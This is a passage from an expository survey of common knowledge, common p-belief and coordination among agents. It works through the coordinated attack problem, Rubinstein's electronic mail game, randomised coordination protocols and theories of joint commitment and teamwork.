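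Halpern and Moses ask when agents themselves can safely make such an assumption. Suppose R2 treats its message as common knowledge as soon as it sends it, and D2 does so on receiving it. For up to 10 milliseconds, R2 may wrongly believe that D2 has the message. Beliefs like these are *internally knowledge consistent* if the system contains a smaller set of runs such that

- the beliefs are always true in these runs;
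- every local state that an agent can ever have also occurs in one of these runs.

An agent then never sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. For the muddy children, the smaller set contains the runs in which they all hear their father at the same instant.

The assumption can fail in databases. When a database with copies at several sites commits a transaction, the sites usually record it at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses call this interval a "window of vulnerability", during which the sites may hold inconsistent histories. If one site has recorded the sale of the last lamp and another has not, an agent that assumes the sites agree may sell the lamp again. The assumption would be safe if nobody could use the lamp's record until every site had updated it, because agents would then see only what they would have seen if the sites had updated together.

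Internal consistency does not protect against effects that the agents cannot observe. If two controllers open valves 10 milliseconds apart, they may never detect the delay, but the pipe between the valves could still burst.

### Common knowledge between events

Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge instead. They give each agent i a local event ψ_i, which is an event that the agent always knows about when it happens, such as receiving a particular message. They write

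K_(i@ψ_i) φ

to mean that ψ_i happens at some time in the run and that agent i knows φ whenever it does. If this is true of every agent, then everyone knows φ at their events. The fact φ is common knowledge between the events if everyone knows φ at their events, everyone knows at their events that everyone knows φ at their events, and so on. Where knowledge does not change over time, this agrees with the old definition.

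The events can be hours apart. In one example, a pigeon that always arrives carries a note to another city in 7 to 8 hours. The note's contents are common knowledge between the sender when she releases the pigeon and the recipient when it arrives. The contents don't become common knowledge at any single moment. Whether they are common knowledge across the two events is a fact about the whole run, and each person shares in that common knowledge at their own event.

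Since the events are chosen in advance, every level of knowledge refers to the same moments. The endless list of levels is therefore equivalent to a fixed-point equation, as it is for strict common knowledge but not for eventual common knowledge.

Earlier variants of common knowledge fixed the times rather than the events. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) describes work by Ben-Zvi and Moses on agents that act an exact amount of time apart. The new definition doesn't require exact times. Friedenberg and Halpern's action-stamped common belief is related, but it ties nested beliefs to the moments when agents act.

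One can prove that a fact is common knowledge in the new sense by using an induction rule. If everyone knows φ at their events in every run where φ is true, then φ is common knowledge between the events in all those runs. Gonczarowski and Moses use this rule to find out which events can support common knowledge. Events *co-occur* if in each run either all of them happen, possibly at different times, or none does. Suppose one of the events can happen only in runs where φ is true. Then the events co-occur if and only if φ is common knowledge between them whenever any of them happens.

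### The emissary

Two generals at separate camps want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are favourable. Each must start preparing at least an hour before the attack. They want to avoid preparing without attacking, attacking alone and attacking in bad conditions. Around noon, the first general learns whether conditions will be favourable and sends an emissary with the news. The emissary always arrives, but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, and they can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

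Waiting for strict common knowledge that conditions are favourable would not work. As with R2's message, the uncertain delivery time prevents common knowledge until sundown, when it is too late to prepare.

The first general sends the news that conditions are favourable, and the second general receives it. These two events co-occur because the emissary always arrives. The first event happens only if conditions are favourable, so it is common knowledge between the two events that conditions are favourable. It is also common knowledge between them that both happen early enough. The first general can therefore start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second when he arrives. They then use sundown as the signal to attack at the same moment.

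The definition does not help if the emissary may get lost, because the first event could then happen without the second. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a defect. They think a state that held even in that case should not be called common knowledge, because the generals cannot coordinate safely there.

### Agreement and equilibrium

They defend their definition by showing that it has the same useful consequences as the old one. An important example is Aumann's 1976 theorem. Suppose agents A and B start with the same probabilities but then learn different things. If it is common knowledge that A now gives a fact probability q_A and B gives it q_B, then q_A = q_B. No finite number of levels of knowledge guarantees this. In the new version, q_A and q_B are the probabilities that A and B assign at their own events, each of which happens at most once in a run.

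The proof uses all the runs in which these probabilities are common knowledge between the events. A's possible local states at its event divide these runs into groups. The fact has probability q_A within each group, so it has probability q_A across all the runs. B's possible local states at its event divide the same runs into different groups, and the fact has probability q_B within each of these. Its probability across all the runs is therefore also q_B, so q_A and q_B are equal.

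The fact must not change over time. Suppose A writes to B on a rainy Monday and the letter arrives on a sunny Tuesday. Then it can be common knowledge between A when sending the letter and B when receiving it that A gives "it is raining today" probability 1 and B gives it probability 0.

Gonczarowski and Moses also apply their definition to a family of 100-period games, again about two generals. An attack succeeds if conditions are good, general A starts by period 49 and general B starts by period 99. A general who has started cannot stop. Success is worth 1 to each general, and in the main result failure is infinitely bad. The games differ in how long messages take and when the generals learn about the conditions.

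The solution has the same form in all of these games. The generals constantly send each other everything they know. Each starts to attack as soon as some pair of events, one for each general, makes it common knowledge between them that conditions are good and that both events happen before the generals' deadlines. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that this is an equilibrium, so neither general can gain by changing strategy alone. They also prove that it never leads to a failed attack, and that it succeeds whenever any other strategies that avoid failure would.

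In one of the games, A learns about the conditions at the start, but A's messages take 50 or 51 periods to reach B. A must therefore start to attack before B can have heard anything. This is safe because B is certain to hear in time and will then attack too. In another game, A's messages may take from 1 to 100 periods. A must then wait for B's reply, and B attacks only if A's message arrives early enough for the reply to reach A before A's deadline. Depending on the delays, then, an agent may be able to commit while the other still knows nothing, or it may need an acknowledgement first.

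### Does anyone have common knowledge?

Besides delay, differences in perception may also be an obstacle to common knowledge. Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that they prevent it even when two people look at the same thing in plain view.

He imagines a game show with two players, Roman and Columba, who reason perfectly. They can see each other's faces and the stage. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 centimetres tall, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. If both press and it isn't taller, or if only one presses, whoever pressed must pay $100. The new mast is 300 centimetres tall, so it is obvious to both that it is taller.

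Lederman's argument uses three premises:

- the players know what follows from the things they know, at least for the steps used in the argument;
- if the mast looks a certain height to a player, that player cannot rule out that it really is that height;
- if the mast looks a certain height to a player, that player cannot rule out that it looks 3 percent shorter to the other.

The hosts teach the players all this in public, so the premises would be common knowledge if ideal reasoners had common knowledge of everything that is public between them. Suppose the mast looks 300 centimetres tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 centimetres tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look about 282 centimetres tall to him. After 37 such steps, the height is 0.97^37 × 300, or about 97 centimetres. If the mast looked that tall to someone, they could not rule out that it was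 shorter than 100 centimetres. So the players do not have the 38th level of knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, and it is not common knowledge that it is.

The 3 percent figure is only an estimate of how well people can compare heights, but the argument works with any fixed percentage above zero. At 1 percent, the chain would need 110 steps instead of 37 to fall below 100 centimetres.

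Lederman describes the argument as an elaboration of Halpern and Moses's, and the apparent heights do form the same kind of chain as the possible sending times of R2's message. But tying knowledge to events does not break this chain, because the uncertainty is about how the mast looks to the other player, not when they see it. Lederman thinks a variant of the argument shows that people never have common knowledge of anything.

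Refuting the sailboat argument requires showing that one of its premises is false or, for some other reason, could not be common knowledge. The third premise is a natural one to challenge, but an opponent would have to show that, at some height, Roman can rule out that the mast looks slightly shorter to Columba than it does to him.

Software agents can sometimes do the equivalent. If two agents receive identical copies of the message "price: 20" over a channel that never corrupts data, neither has to wonder whether the other received 19.4. The chain could start again if the message contains the phrase "in good condition" and each agent is unsure how strictly the other interprets it.

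*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts arguments of this kind, and with them the conclusion that ordinary people lack common knowledge. It keeps the theories that use common knowledge by treating them as descriptions of ideally rational people, who are different in kind from us. Such theories then no longer predict how we behave. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, rejects the definition by levels. She proposes that a group has common knowledge when signals such as eye contact unite its members in a single state of mind whose content must be true. On that view, Roman and Columba may still have common knowledge despite a failure at the 38th level.

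Gonczarowski and Moses justify their definition by its consequences. It would be in doubt if agents could have common knowledge between events and still disagree about probabilities in the way their theorem forbids, or if one of them could still end up attacking alone. Their proofs rule this out within their model, so a critic would have to find something about real agents that the model leaves out. The players in Lederman's example, Roman and Columba, lack common knowledge under the new definition too, so the example is not a counterexample of this sort. It raises a different challenge, because they seem to have every reason to press their buttons anyway.

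## High probability in place of certainty

Roman and Columba can both see that the new mast is taller, so each has to worry only about whether the other will press. With $1,000 to win and $100 to lose, pressing makes money on average if the chance that the other will press is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Many agreements carry a similar risk that an agent can sensibly take without being certain of anything about the other. For these agreements, "thinks very likely" can replace "knows" throughout the definition of common knowledge.

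Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, made this replacement. Let p be a probability, such as 0.95.

- An agent *p-believes* φ if φ has probability at least p given the agent's local state.
- An event F is *p-evident* if every member of the group p-believes F whenever F is true.
- φ is *common p-belief* if some p-evident event F is true and every member p-believes φ whenever F is true.

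It follows that everyone p-believes φ, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes φ, and so on without end. In symbols, let E^p_G φ mean that every member of G p-believes φ. Common p-belief is then the weakest solution of

X ↔ E^p_G φ ∧ E^p_G X.

This equation has separate terms for belief in φ and belief in X, because an agent can be 95 percent sure of each of two facts but less than 95 percent sure that both are true. Common p-belief is essentially common knowledge when p = 1, but when p is smaller, a statement can be common p-belief and still be false.

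### One message and no reply

Suppose a supplier offers a discount to two buyers' agents, A and B, if both order on the same day. The discount is available on half of all days, at random, and the supplier tells only A when it is available. If both agents order on a day with the discount, each gains 1. An agent that orders alone, or on a day without the discount, loses 4. An agent that does not order gains and loses nothing.

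If A knows that the discount is on and assigns probability p to B ordering, A expects to gain p − 4(1 − p) by ordering. This is at least 0 when p is at least 0.8. If A lost M instead of 4 by ordering alone, the threshold would be M/(M + 1).

On days with the discount, A sends B a single message. The network loses it 5 percent of the time, and B does not reply. Suppose that A orders whenever the discount is on and B orders whenever the message arrives:

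| What happens | Probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, so no message | 50% | Does not order | Does not order |
| Discount, but the message goes missing | 2.5% | Orders | Does not order |
| Discount, and the message arrives | 47.5% | Orders | Orders |

The two rules are an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing its own. When the discount is on, A believes with probability 0.95 that B will order, so A's expected gain from ordering is 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. If B has the message, it is certain that A is ordering, so it orders too. If B has no message, it is about 95 percent sure that there is no discount, so it stays out.

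Let F be the event that the message arrives. Whenever F is true, B is certain of it and A gives it probability 0.95, so F is 0.95-evident. Both agents also know then that the discount is on. They therefore have common 0.95-belief in both the delivery and the discount, which is more than the 0.8 they need.

This is consistent with the proof that the two generals can never attack. That proof covers only protocols under which neither general ever attacks alone, whereas here A orders alone on 5 percent of the days with a discount.

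Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyse this game as a coordinated attack. They also describe a general result, building on Monderer and Samet's work, for games with finitely many players and actions. If such a game has an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, and any player would lose by changing its action alone, then the equilibrium survives when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1.

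Aumann's agreement theorem also holds in a weaker form. If two agents started with the same probabilities, and the probabilities they now give to some fact are common p-belief, those two probabilities differ by at most 1 − p. In the discount game, the difference reaches this limit. When the message arrives, A gives probability 0.95 to its having arrived, B gives probability 1, and these two probabilities are common 0.95-belief.

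### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that having B acknowledge the message can make the system worse. In the game, each player's computer automatically answers every message it receives, including acknowledgements, so the exchange ends only when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides what to do.

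With the numbers of the discount game, the possibilities begin like this:

| Messages sent by A | Messages sent by B | How the exchange ended | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | There was no discount | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | A's first message went missing | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1 | B's first message went missing | 2.375% |
| 2 | 1 | A's second message went missing | 2.256% |
| 2 | 2 | B's second message went missing | 2.143% |

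Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either its own message went missing, with probability 2.5 percent, or B's reply did, with probability 2.375 percent. The chance that A's message went missing is therefore

2.5 / (2.5 + 2.375) = 1 / (2 − 0.05) ≈ 0.513.

The same figure applies to any agent whose latest message has had no reply. From this it follows by induction that rational agents never order:

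1. If there is no discount, A does not order, because it would lose 4 whatever B did.
2. If B has received nothing, the probability that there is no discount is 0.952. Even if A would order on every day with a discount, B could expect only 0.048 − 4 × 0.952 = −3.76 from ordering, so it stays out.
3. If A has sent one message and received no reply, the probability that B received nothing is 0.513, and then B stays out by step 2. Ordering brings A at most 0.487 − 4 × 0.513 = −1.56, so A stays out.
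4. If B has sent one message and received no reply to it, the probability that A is in the position of step 3 is 0.513. B therefore stays out for the same reason as A.

Each later step repeats this calculation with one more message. However many messages arrive, neither agent orders.

### Why more acknowledgements make things worse

When B never replied, A learned nothing from silence and could go on giving delivery a probability of 0.95. Once B's computer replies automatically, silence is evidence that either A's message or the reply was lost, and the two cases are almost equally likely. Since the exchange always ends with a missing message, one of the agents is always unsure whether its last message or the reply to it was lost.

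The problem remains even on a more reliable network. If the network loses a fraction ε of messages and an agent hears no reply, the probability that its own message was lost, rather than the reply, is 1/(2 − ε). Reducing ε makes losses rarer, but this probability stays above one half for every positive ε. Morris and Shin show that in this system it is never common p-belief that conditions are good, for any p of one half or more.

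The number of levels of knowledge is therefore a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. After 17 deliveries in the electronic mail game, the agents have 17 levels of "everyone knows" about the discount, but the discount is not even common 0.5-belief. When A sends one message and B sends no reply, A does not know that B knows of the discount, so the second level fails. Yet the discount is common 0.95-belief, and the agents can order.

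A limit on the number of messages makes joint orders possible again. Suppose the exchange stops after N messages even if all of them arrive. The sender of the last message expects no reply, so it gives delivery probability 0.95 and can order. Any agent whose exchange broke off earlier is still in the position of steps 2 to 4 and stays out. In the best equilibrium, the agents therefore order together only if all N messages arrive:

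| Maximum number of messages | Chance of a joint order when the discount is on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

A would do better to send extra copies of its first message and ask for no reply. If losses are independent, at least one of two copies arrives 99.75 percent of the time, and B can order if it receives either.

Real agents can often choose whether to reply, unlike the computers in Rubinstein's model. *Faulty Communication* finds that his conclusion may still hold when agents have this choice. It does hold with more realistic timing, and with groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

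### Binding the agents to a rule

The unravelling also depends on each agent deciding for itself after seeing its messages. Morris and Shin contrast this with agents that follow instructions. Suppose the designers of A and B agree in advance that A will order whenever the discount is on, and B whenever it has received at least one message. The agents then order together on 95 percent of days with a discount, even with endless acknowledgements, because B's action depends only on whether the first message arrives.

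Both sides gain from this rule on average. On days with a discount, A expects 0.75 and B expects 0.95. But when A receives no reply, it expects to lose 1.56 by following the rule and would prefer to stay out. If B foresees that A will do so, the rule fails. The designers therefore have to prevent A from reconsidering after it has seen its inbox, or set a penalty large enough to deter it. Morris and Shin point out that agents bound in this way can coordinate with high probability without common p-belief.

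Another remedy is to change what each agent can lose. In the original game, an agent that stays out loses nothing when the other orders alone. Suppose instead that both lose 4 if only one of them orders on a day with a discount. If B orders with probability p, A expects 5p − 4 from ordering and −4p from staying out. Ordering is better when p is at least 4/9, or about 0.444. After sending one message and receiving no reply, A assigns probability 0.487 to B ordering, so A orders too, and the equilibrium in which both order holds despite the acknowledgements.

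A threshold below one half has a further advantage. Morris and Shin cite a theorem of Kajii and Morris for agents who start with the same probabilities. If a fact is true with probability 1 − δ and p is less than one half, the fact is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

For p = 4/9, this bound is 1 − 5δ. If the discount were on 99 percent of the time (δ = 0.01), it would be common 4/9-belief at least 95 percent of the time under any message system, including the electronic mail game.

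The threshold can also differ from one agent to another. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither player knows how patient the other is. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. A cooperative player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let λ be the value to a player of a gain in the next round, as a fraction of its value now. For these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if the player thinks the other is cooperative with probability at least

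(1 − λ)/(2λ).

A player with λ = 0.5 needs a probability of 0.5, and a more patient one with λ = 0.8 needs only 0.125. Maor and Solan replace the fixed p of p-belief with a function f that gives each player its own threshold. They use the resulting "common f-belief" to work out when cooperation can last.

### Delays and finely graded choices

Epsilon-common knowledge lets agents that follow a program act within a short time of each other. Morris and Shin show that it may not be enough to get self-interested agents to do the same. Suppose A's message to B, like R2's to D2, carries no timestamp and takes either 0 or 10 milliseconds to arrive, with equal probability. Each agent gains 1 unit of payoff per second while both are acting and loses 4 units per second while it acts alone.

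If B plans to start y milliseconds after receiving the message, then between y and y + 10 milliseconds after sending it, A believes there is a one-half probability that B has started. Acting during that time would bring A an average of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 per second, so A waits until y + 10. If A plans to start x milliseconds after sending the message, then by the same reasoning B waits until x milliseconds after receiving it, when B is certain that A has started. For them to act in equilibrium, x would have to equal both y + 10 and y, which is impossible, so neither ever starts.

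Self-interested agents can still coordinate when they have some slack in their timing. In their result for generals with separate deadlines, Gonczarowski and Moses assume that a failed attack is infinitely bad. They note that the result has a counterpart for finite losses, which uses common p-belief between events instead of common knowledge between events.

High probability can also fail to substitute for certainty when agents choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin imagine two friends choosing where to meet on a street with an open-air bar at point 0 and a restaurant at point 1. Both want to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. The local friend sees the weather, and the visitor has a forecast that is wrong, say, 5 percent of the time. Each loses the square of the distance between them, so each does best to stand at the probability-weighted average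 of the places where the other might be.

Let x_d and x_w be the local's positions in dry and wet weather, and y_d and y_w the visitor's positions after a dry and a wet forecast. Then

x_d = 0.95 y_d + 0.05 y_w and x_w = 0.05 y_d + 0.95 y_w.

Subtracting gives x_w − x_d = 0.9(y_w − y_d). The visitor reasons in the same way, so y_w − y_d = 0.9(x_w − x_d). The gap between the local's two positions therefore equals 0.81 times itself, so it must be zero. In equilibrium, both friends go to the same spot whatever the weather, even though the weather is common 0.95-belief. If they could choose only between the bar and the restaurant, the visitor could safely follow the forecast. Agents that must match each other's choices using slightly different information may thus do better choosing from a short list of options than choosing any number they like.

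### Must rational agents unravel?

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) thinks the result of the electronic mail game is a reason to reject one of the game's assumptions. He finds it absurd that two generals could exchange seventeen messages about an attack and then rationally stay in camp. He cites several experiments on similar games, in which people often take the risk after only a few messages.

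He questions the assumption that the agents have common certainty that they are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected gain. In step 3 of the induction, A stays out because it is certain that B is rational and will stay out in step 2. In step 4, B must be certain that A reasons in this way. Each further step adds a layer of certainty, so the conclusion that the agents never order, however many messages arrive, depends on all the layers.

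Lederman shows that a small departure from this assumption can stop the unravelling. His idea also works with the numbers of the discount game. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.7 probability that A is reckless, meaning that A orders whenever the discount is on, whatever B does. In fact, A is rational and knows what B thinks.

| Who decides | What it has seen | Probability that the other orders | Decision |
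|---|---|---|---|
| B | One message from A | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.487 ≈ 0.85 | Orders |
| A | No reply to its first message | 0.487 | Stays out |
| A | At least one reply from B | 1 | Orders |
| B | Two or more messages from A | 1 | Orders |

In the first row, B expects a reckless A to order whether or not B's reply arrived, and a rational A to order only if it did. Every decision in the table is rational, and the agents order together once A has received a reply.

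A doubt of 0.7 is large, but B could be certain that A is rational and doubt only whether A is certain that B is rational. Lederman shows that for any n, players can have n levels of certainty about each other's rationality and still coordinate after finitely many messages. He compares common knowledge of rationality to the point masses of physics, which simplify calculations but give wrong predictions for some real objects.

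Rubinstein's theorem still holds, despite Lederman's argument, for players who satisfy its assumptions. People probably do not, but some software agents might come close. If A and B ran the same published program for maximising expected gain, and each knew this, they would have little of the doubt that allows Lederman's players to coordinate. Their designers would be wiser to drop the acknowledgements. Lederman's argument also does not help a protocol that must guarantee that neither agent acts alone, as Halpern and Moses required of their generals.

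### A random number of levels

So far the agents have known how often messages are lost. The network may instead fail in whatever way is worst for them. Varghese and Lynch designed a randomised protocol for this case, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) analyses it in terms of knowledge.

The agents communicate for R rounds and follow their programs faithfully. Each starts with 1 if it is ready to act and 0 if it is not. An adversary chooses these starting values and decides in advance which messages to destroy, but it cannot see the agents' random choices. The protocol must meet three requirements:

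- if any agent starts with 0, no agent acts;
- if all start with 1 and every message arrives, all of them act;
- whatever the adversary does, the probability that some agents act and others do not is at most ε.

No protocol without randomness can achieve ε = 0, by the same kind of argument that defeated the generals. Varghese and Lynch's protocol achieves ε = 1/R as follows:

1. Before the first round, one agent draws a secret key k at random from the numbers 1 to R.
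2. In every round, each agent sends all the others everything it knows, including the starting values and the key if it has them.
3. Each agent keeps track of its *information level*, which starts at 0. It rises to 1 when the agent has heard from all the others, directly or through someone else. It rises to 2 when the agent has heard that all the others have reached level 1, and so on.
4. After R rounds, an agent acts if it knows that everyone started with 1 and its level is at least k.

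An agent can reach level 4 only after every other agent has reached level 3, so two agents' final levels never differ by more than one. Suppose that A and B are both ready and communicate for ten rounds. The adversary lets every message through for three rounds. In the fourth round it lets through only B's message to A, and after that nothing. A finishes at level 4 and B at level 3:

| Key | What happens | Probability |
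|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Both act | 30% |
| 4 | Only A acts | 10% |
| 5 to 10 | Neither acts | 60% |

The agents disagree only if the key equals the higher of their two levels. The adversary cannot see the key, so its chance of causing a disagreement is at most 1/R. If it destroys nothing, both agents reach level 10 and act regardless of the key.

This guarantee requires 100 rounds to reduce the risk to 1 percent. When losses are random and independent, sending repeated copies of one message requires far less communication. If A always acts and sends B ten copies of its message over a network that loses 5 percent of messages, the chance that B receives none is about one in ten trillion. But an adversary could destroy all ten copies every time, so that A always acts alone.

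The protocol also relies on agents obeying it. In the example, if the key is 4, A can see that its own level is only just high enough and that B may be one level short. A self-interested A might then hold back.

### Information levels as levels of knowledge

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that information levels are exactly levels of knowledge. Let φ describe the agents' starting values. For ℓ of 1 or more, agent i has level ℓ if and only if

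K_i E^(ℓ−1) φ holds and K_i E^ℓ φ does not.

An agent at level 1 knows the starting values. At level 2, it knows that everyone knows them, and at level 3, it knows that everyone knows that everyone knows them. Under the protocol, an agent therefore acts if it knows the key and K_i E^(k−1) holds for "everyone is ready".

If the agents always acted at a fixed level, such as level 4, the adversary could stop the messages when only one agent had reached it, and the agents would disagree every time. With a random key, the adversary can still leave the agents one level apart, but it doesn't know which gap will make them disagree.

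The same analysis settles how good such a protocol can be. Varghese and Lynch had proved only that the worst-case probability of disagreement is at least 1/(R + 1), slightly less than the 1/R that their protocol achieves. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise the lower bound to 1/R, so the protocol is optimal. Their proof follows a chain of runs that agents cannot tell apart. In terms of levels, the argument has three steps:

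1. An agent at level 0 has not heard from some other agent, which may have started with 0. If it did, no agent may act, so an agent at level 0 must act with probability 0.
2. An agent at level ℓ cannot rule out a run in which some other agent reached only level ℓ − 1. In that run, their probabilities of acting can differ by at most ε, since otherwise they would disagree too often. Each level therefore adds at most ε, and an agent at level ℓ acts with probability at most ℓε.
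3. If everyone is ready and every message arrives, all the agents reach level R and must act with probability 1. So Rε is at least 1, and ε is at least 1/R.

The older proof, as Aspnes presents it in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), differs in the first step by allowing an agent at level 0 to act with probability up to ε, which gives (R + 1)ε ≥ 1. But the requirement that nobody act when any agent starts with 0 rules this out. For ten rounds, the correction raises the lower bound on ε from about 9.1 percent to 10 percent.

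Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove their bound for the worst case, although they word the theorem as if it applied to every run. When everyone is ready and every message arrives, for example, the agents never disagree. The bound also depends on how many messages the adversary may destroy. If at least one message between two agents must get through in each round, the chain of indistinguishable runs becomes much longer, and the lower bound falls to a constant times 3^(−R). Varghese and Lynch's protocol still works on such a network, but it may no longer be the best.

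## Joint plans and recorded obligations

The agents in Varghese and Lynch's protocol follow a program that fixes in advance when each of them acts and when the exchange ends. Agents that form a plan as they go have no such program, and one of them may learn something that makes the plan pointless. Each agent needs to know whether the others still intend to carry it out. Some researchers on multi-agent systems therefore treat a commitment as a state of mind that a team shares, while others treat it as an entry in a public record of who owes what to whom.

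### A goal that a team shares

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, start from two drivers in a convoy. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each driver intends to play their part as long as the other does, and both have common belief that this is so. (Levesque and his co-authors call it "mutual belief", but they mean all the levels.)

This is not enough to keep the convoy together. If A realises that they do not know where B lives after all, A can no longer lead, and nothing in the agreement stops A from driving off without telling B. B may also be afraid to stop for car trouble, because A might conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

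Their remedy is the *joint persistent goal*, which Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, use in a wider account of why agents form teams. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, for a reason q, if three clauses hold:

1. They have common belief that p is not yet true.
2. They have common belief that each of them wants p to become true.
3. Until they have common belief that p is true, that p can never be true or that q no longer holds, they have common belief that each of them has p as a *weak goal*.

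An agent has p as a weak goal in either of two cases. It may think p has not yet been achieved and want to achieve it. Or it may have privately concluded that p is true, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, and want to make that conclusion common belief.

Clause 3 would not work with an ordinary goal, because a driver who privately found that p was impossible would stop wanting it at once and break the clause before the other driver could know. The weak goal covers the time from that discovery until both drivers share it.

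Suppose the buyer's agent and the seller's agent have a joint persistent goal to get a lamp to the buyer by Friday, and the seller's agent learns that the last lamp is broken. It gives up on delivering the lamp, but it must now try to make it common belief that the lamp can't be delivered. Until that happens, the buyer's agent has to keep doing its part, even if it suspects that the seller's agent has given up. This is reasonable because the seller's agent has a duty to tell the buyer's agent when its efforts are futile. If the lamp does arrive, the seller's agent must likewise show that it has. Levesque and colleagues think this is why contracts normally call for concrete deliverables.

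They assume that the agents can always reach the common belief they need, which is doubtful if the link between them may fail permanently. If the seller's agent can never be sure that its message arrived, its duty to report may never end. The reason q can prevent this if it includes an expiry date. If q is "it is not yet midnight on Friday" and both agents can see the same clock, then at midnight they have common belief that the plan is over, even if no message has arrived.

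Belief is also easier to achieve than knowledge, since it may be false. Agents that assume their messages will be delivered can reach common belief with a single message. But if the network loses that message, the sender believes in an agreement that does not exist.

*Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (Smith and Cohen, 1996) shows how two agents can form a joint goal through a request and a confirmation. The requester takes on the duty to report as soon as it makes the request, before the other agent has agreed, and is released if the other refuses. The theorem that this exchange creates a joint persistent goal assumes that the agents have common knowledge that both messages were sent and received, but they cannot gain that common knowledge over a lossy network.

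### Teamwork when messages cost something

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe built the theory into a program called STEAM, which ran teams of simulated helicopter pilots and football players. Tambe's earlier pilots had followed hand-written coordination plans, which failed whenever something unforeseen happened. One commander ended a battle and flew home without the rest of the company. On another mission, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

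A STEAM pilot can end a team activity only by updating what the team believes, so the commander would have had to tell the others before leaving. The pilots also track which team members each activity depends on. If the team loses its only scout, the remaining members look for a replacement.

STEAM also borrows from Grosz, Sidner and Kraus's theory of SharedPlans. In a SharedPlan, the members need common belief about their steps as well as their goal, since teammates who pursue one goal by different methods may undo each other's work. A member does not need to know how a teammate will carry out its step, as long as it believes the teammate has some way to do so. Rich and Sidner based another program, COLLAGEN, on this theory.

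Reporting everything would swamp a team with messages, and in a war zone each message carries a risk. A STEAM pilot therefore weighs the cost of a message against the harm that silence might do. Let τ be the probability that the team does not already share the news. The pilot sends a message if

τ × (cost of miscoordination) > cost of the message.

If miscoordination would lose 100 units of utility and sending a message would lose 2, the pilot sends the message when τ is above 2 percent. STEAM itself estimates τ only as low, medium or high. In good visibility, pilots do not announce that they have reached a point on their route, because the others can see it too. They do report an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it, because a misunderstanding could be disastrous. Agents using STEAM thus accept a small risk that common belief is missing, as the agents in the discount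 game did.

### Beliefs at the moment of acting

A team with a joint persistent goal has common belief in the goal while all its members are pursuing it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that agents can act jointly without ever having common belief in what they are doing.

In their example, General Y finds an enemy camped in a valley but is too weak to attack alone. She knows that General Z, who has not heard of the enemy, will arrive at noon the next day, after she has had to move on. Following her training, she sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy retreats into the traps and is defeated.

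The two generals defeat the enemy together, but they never have common belief in the plan. Until noon Z does not know that the enemy is there, and from 11:30 Y thinks that Z will never come. Each does have the right beliefs when acting. When Y sets the traps, she believes that Z will attack. When Z attacks, he believes that Y set the traps and that, when she did so, she believed he would attack. This nesting of beliefs continues through every level.

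Friedenberg and Halpern call this *time-stamped common belief*. It assigns one time to each agent in each run, here when Y sets the traps and when Z arrives. Halpern and Moses's timestamped common knowledge is similar, but it uses the same clock reading for every agent.

A single time for each agent is too few if Y sets traps south of the enemy and later sets more to the west. She needs the right beliefs on both occasions. *Action-stamped common belief* allows for this. Let E^a_G φ mean that whenever a member of G acts for the group's plan, at any time in the run, that member believes φ. Then φ is action-stamped common belief, written C^a_G φ, if

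E^a_G φ, E^a_G E^a_G φ, E^a_G E^a_G E^a_G φ, ...

all hold. The idea resembles common knowledge between events, but it uses belief, and an agent may act many times or not at all.

### Necessary and sufficient, in a sense

To explain what makes behaviour joint, Friedenberg and Halpern describe two robbers, Jasper and Horace, who independently break into the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the security systems. By luck they disable different halves, and both get away with the money. Neither robber was counting on the other, even though their actions fit together.

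For behaviour to be joint, Friedenberg and Halpern require each member to believe χ, the statement that every member does its part whenever it should, whenever it acts for the group. They prove that this requirement is met throughout a system exactly when χ is action-stamped common belief throughout the system.

The proof starts from the requirement. If every member that acts believes χ when it acts, in every possible run, then E^a χ is true at every point. Agents believe whatever is true at every point, so members also believe E^a χ when they act, which makes E^a E^a χ true at every point. Repeating this step gives all the higher levels. Conversely, action-stamped common belief implies the requirement, because the requirement is its first level.

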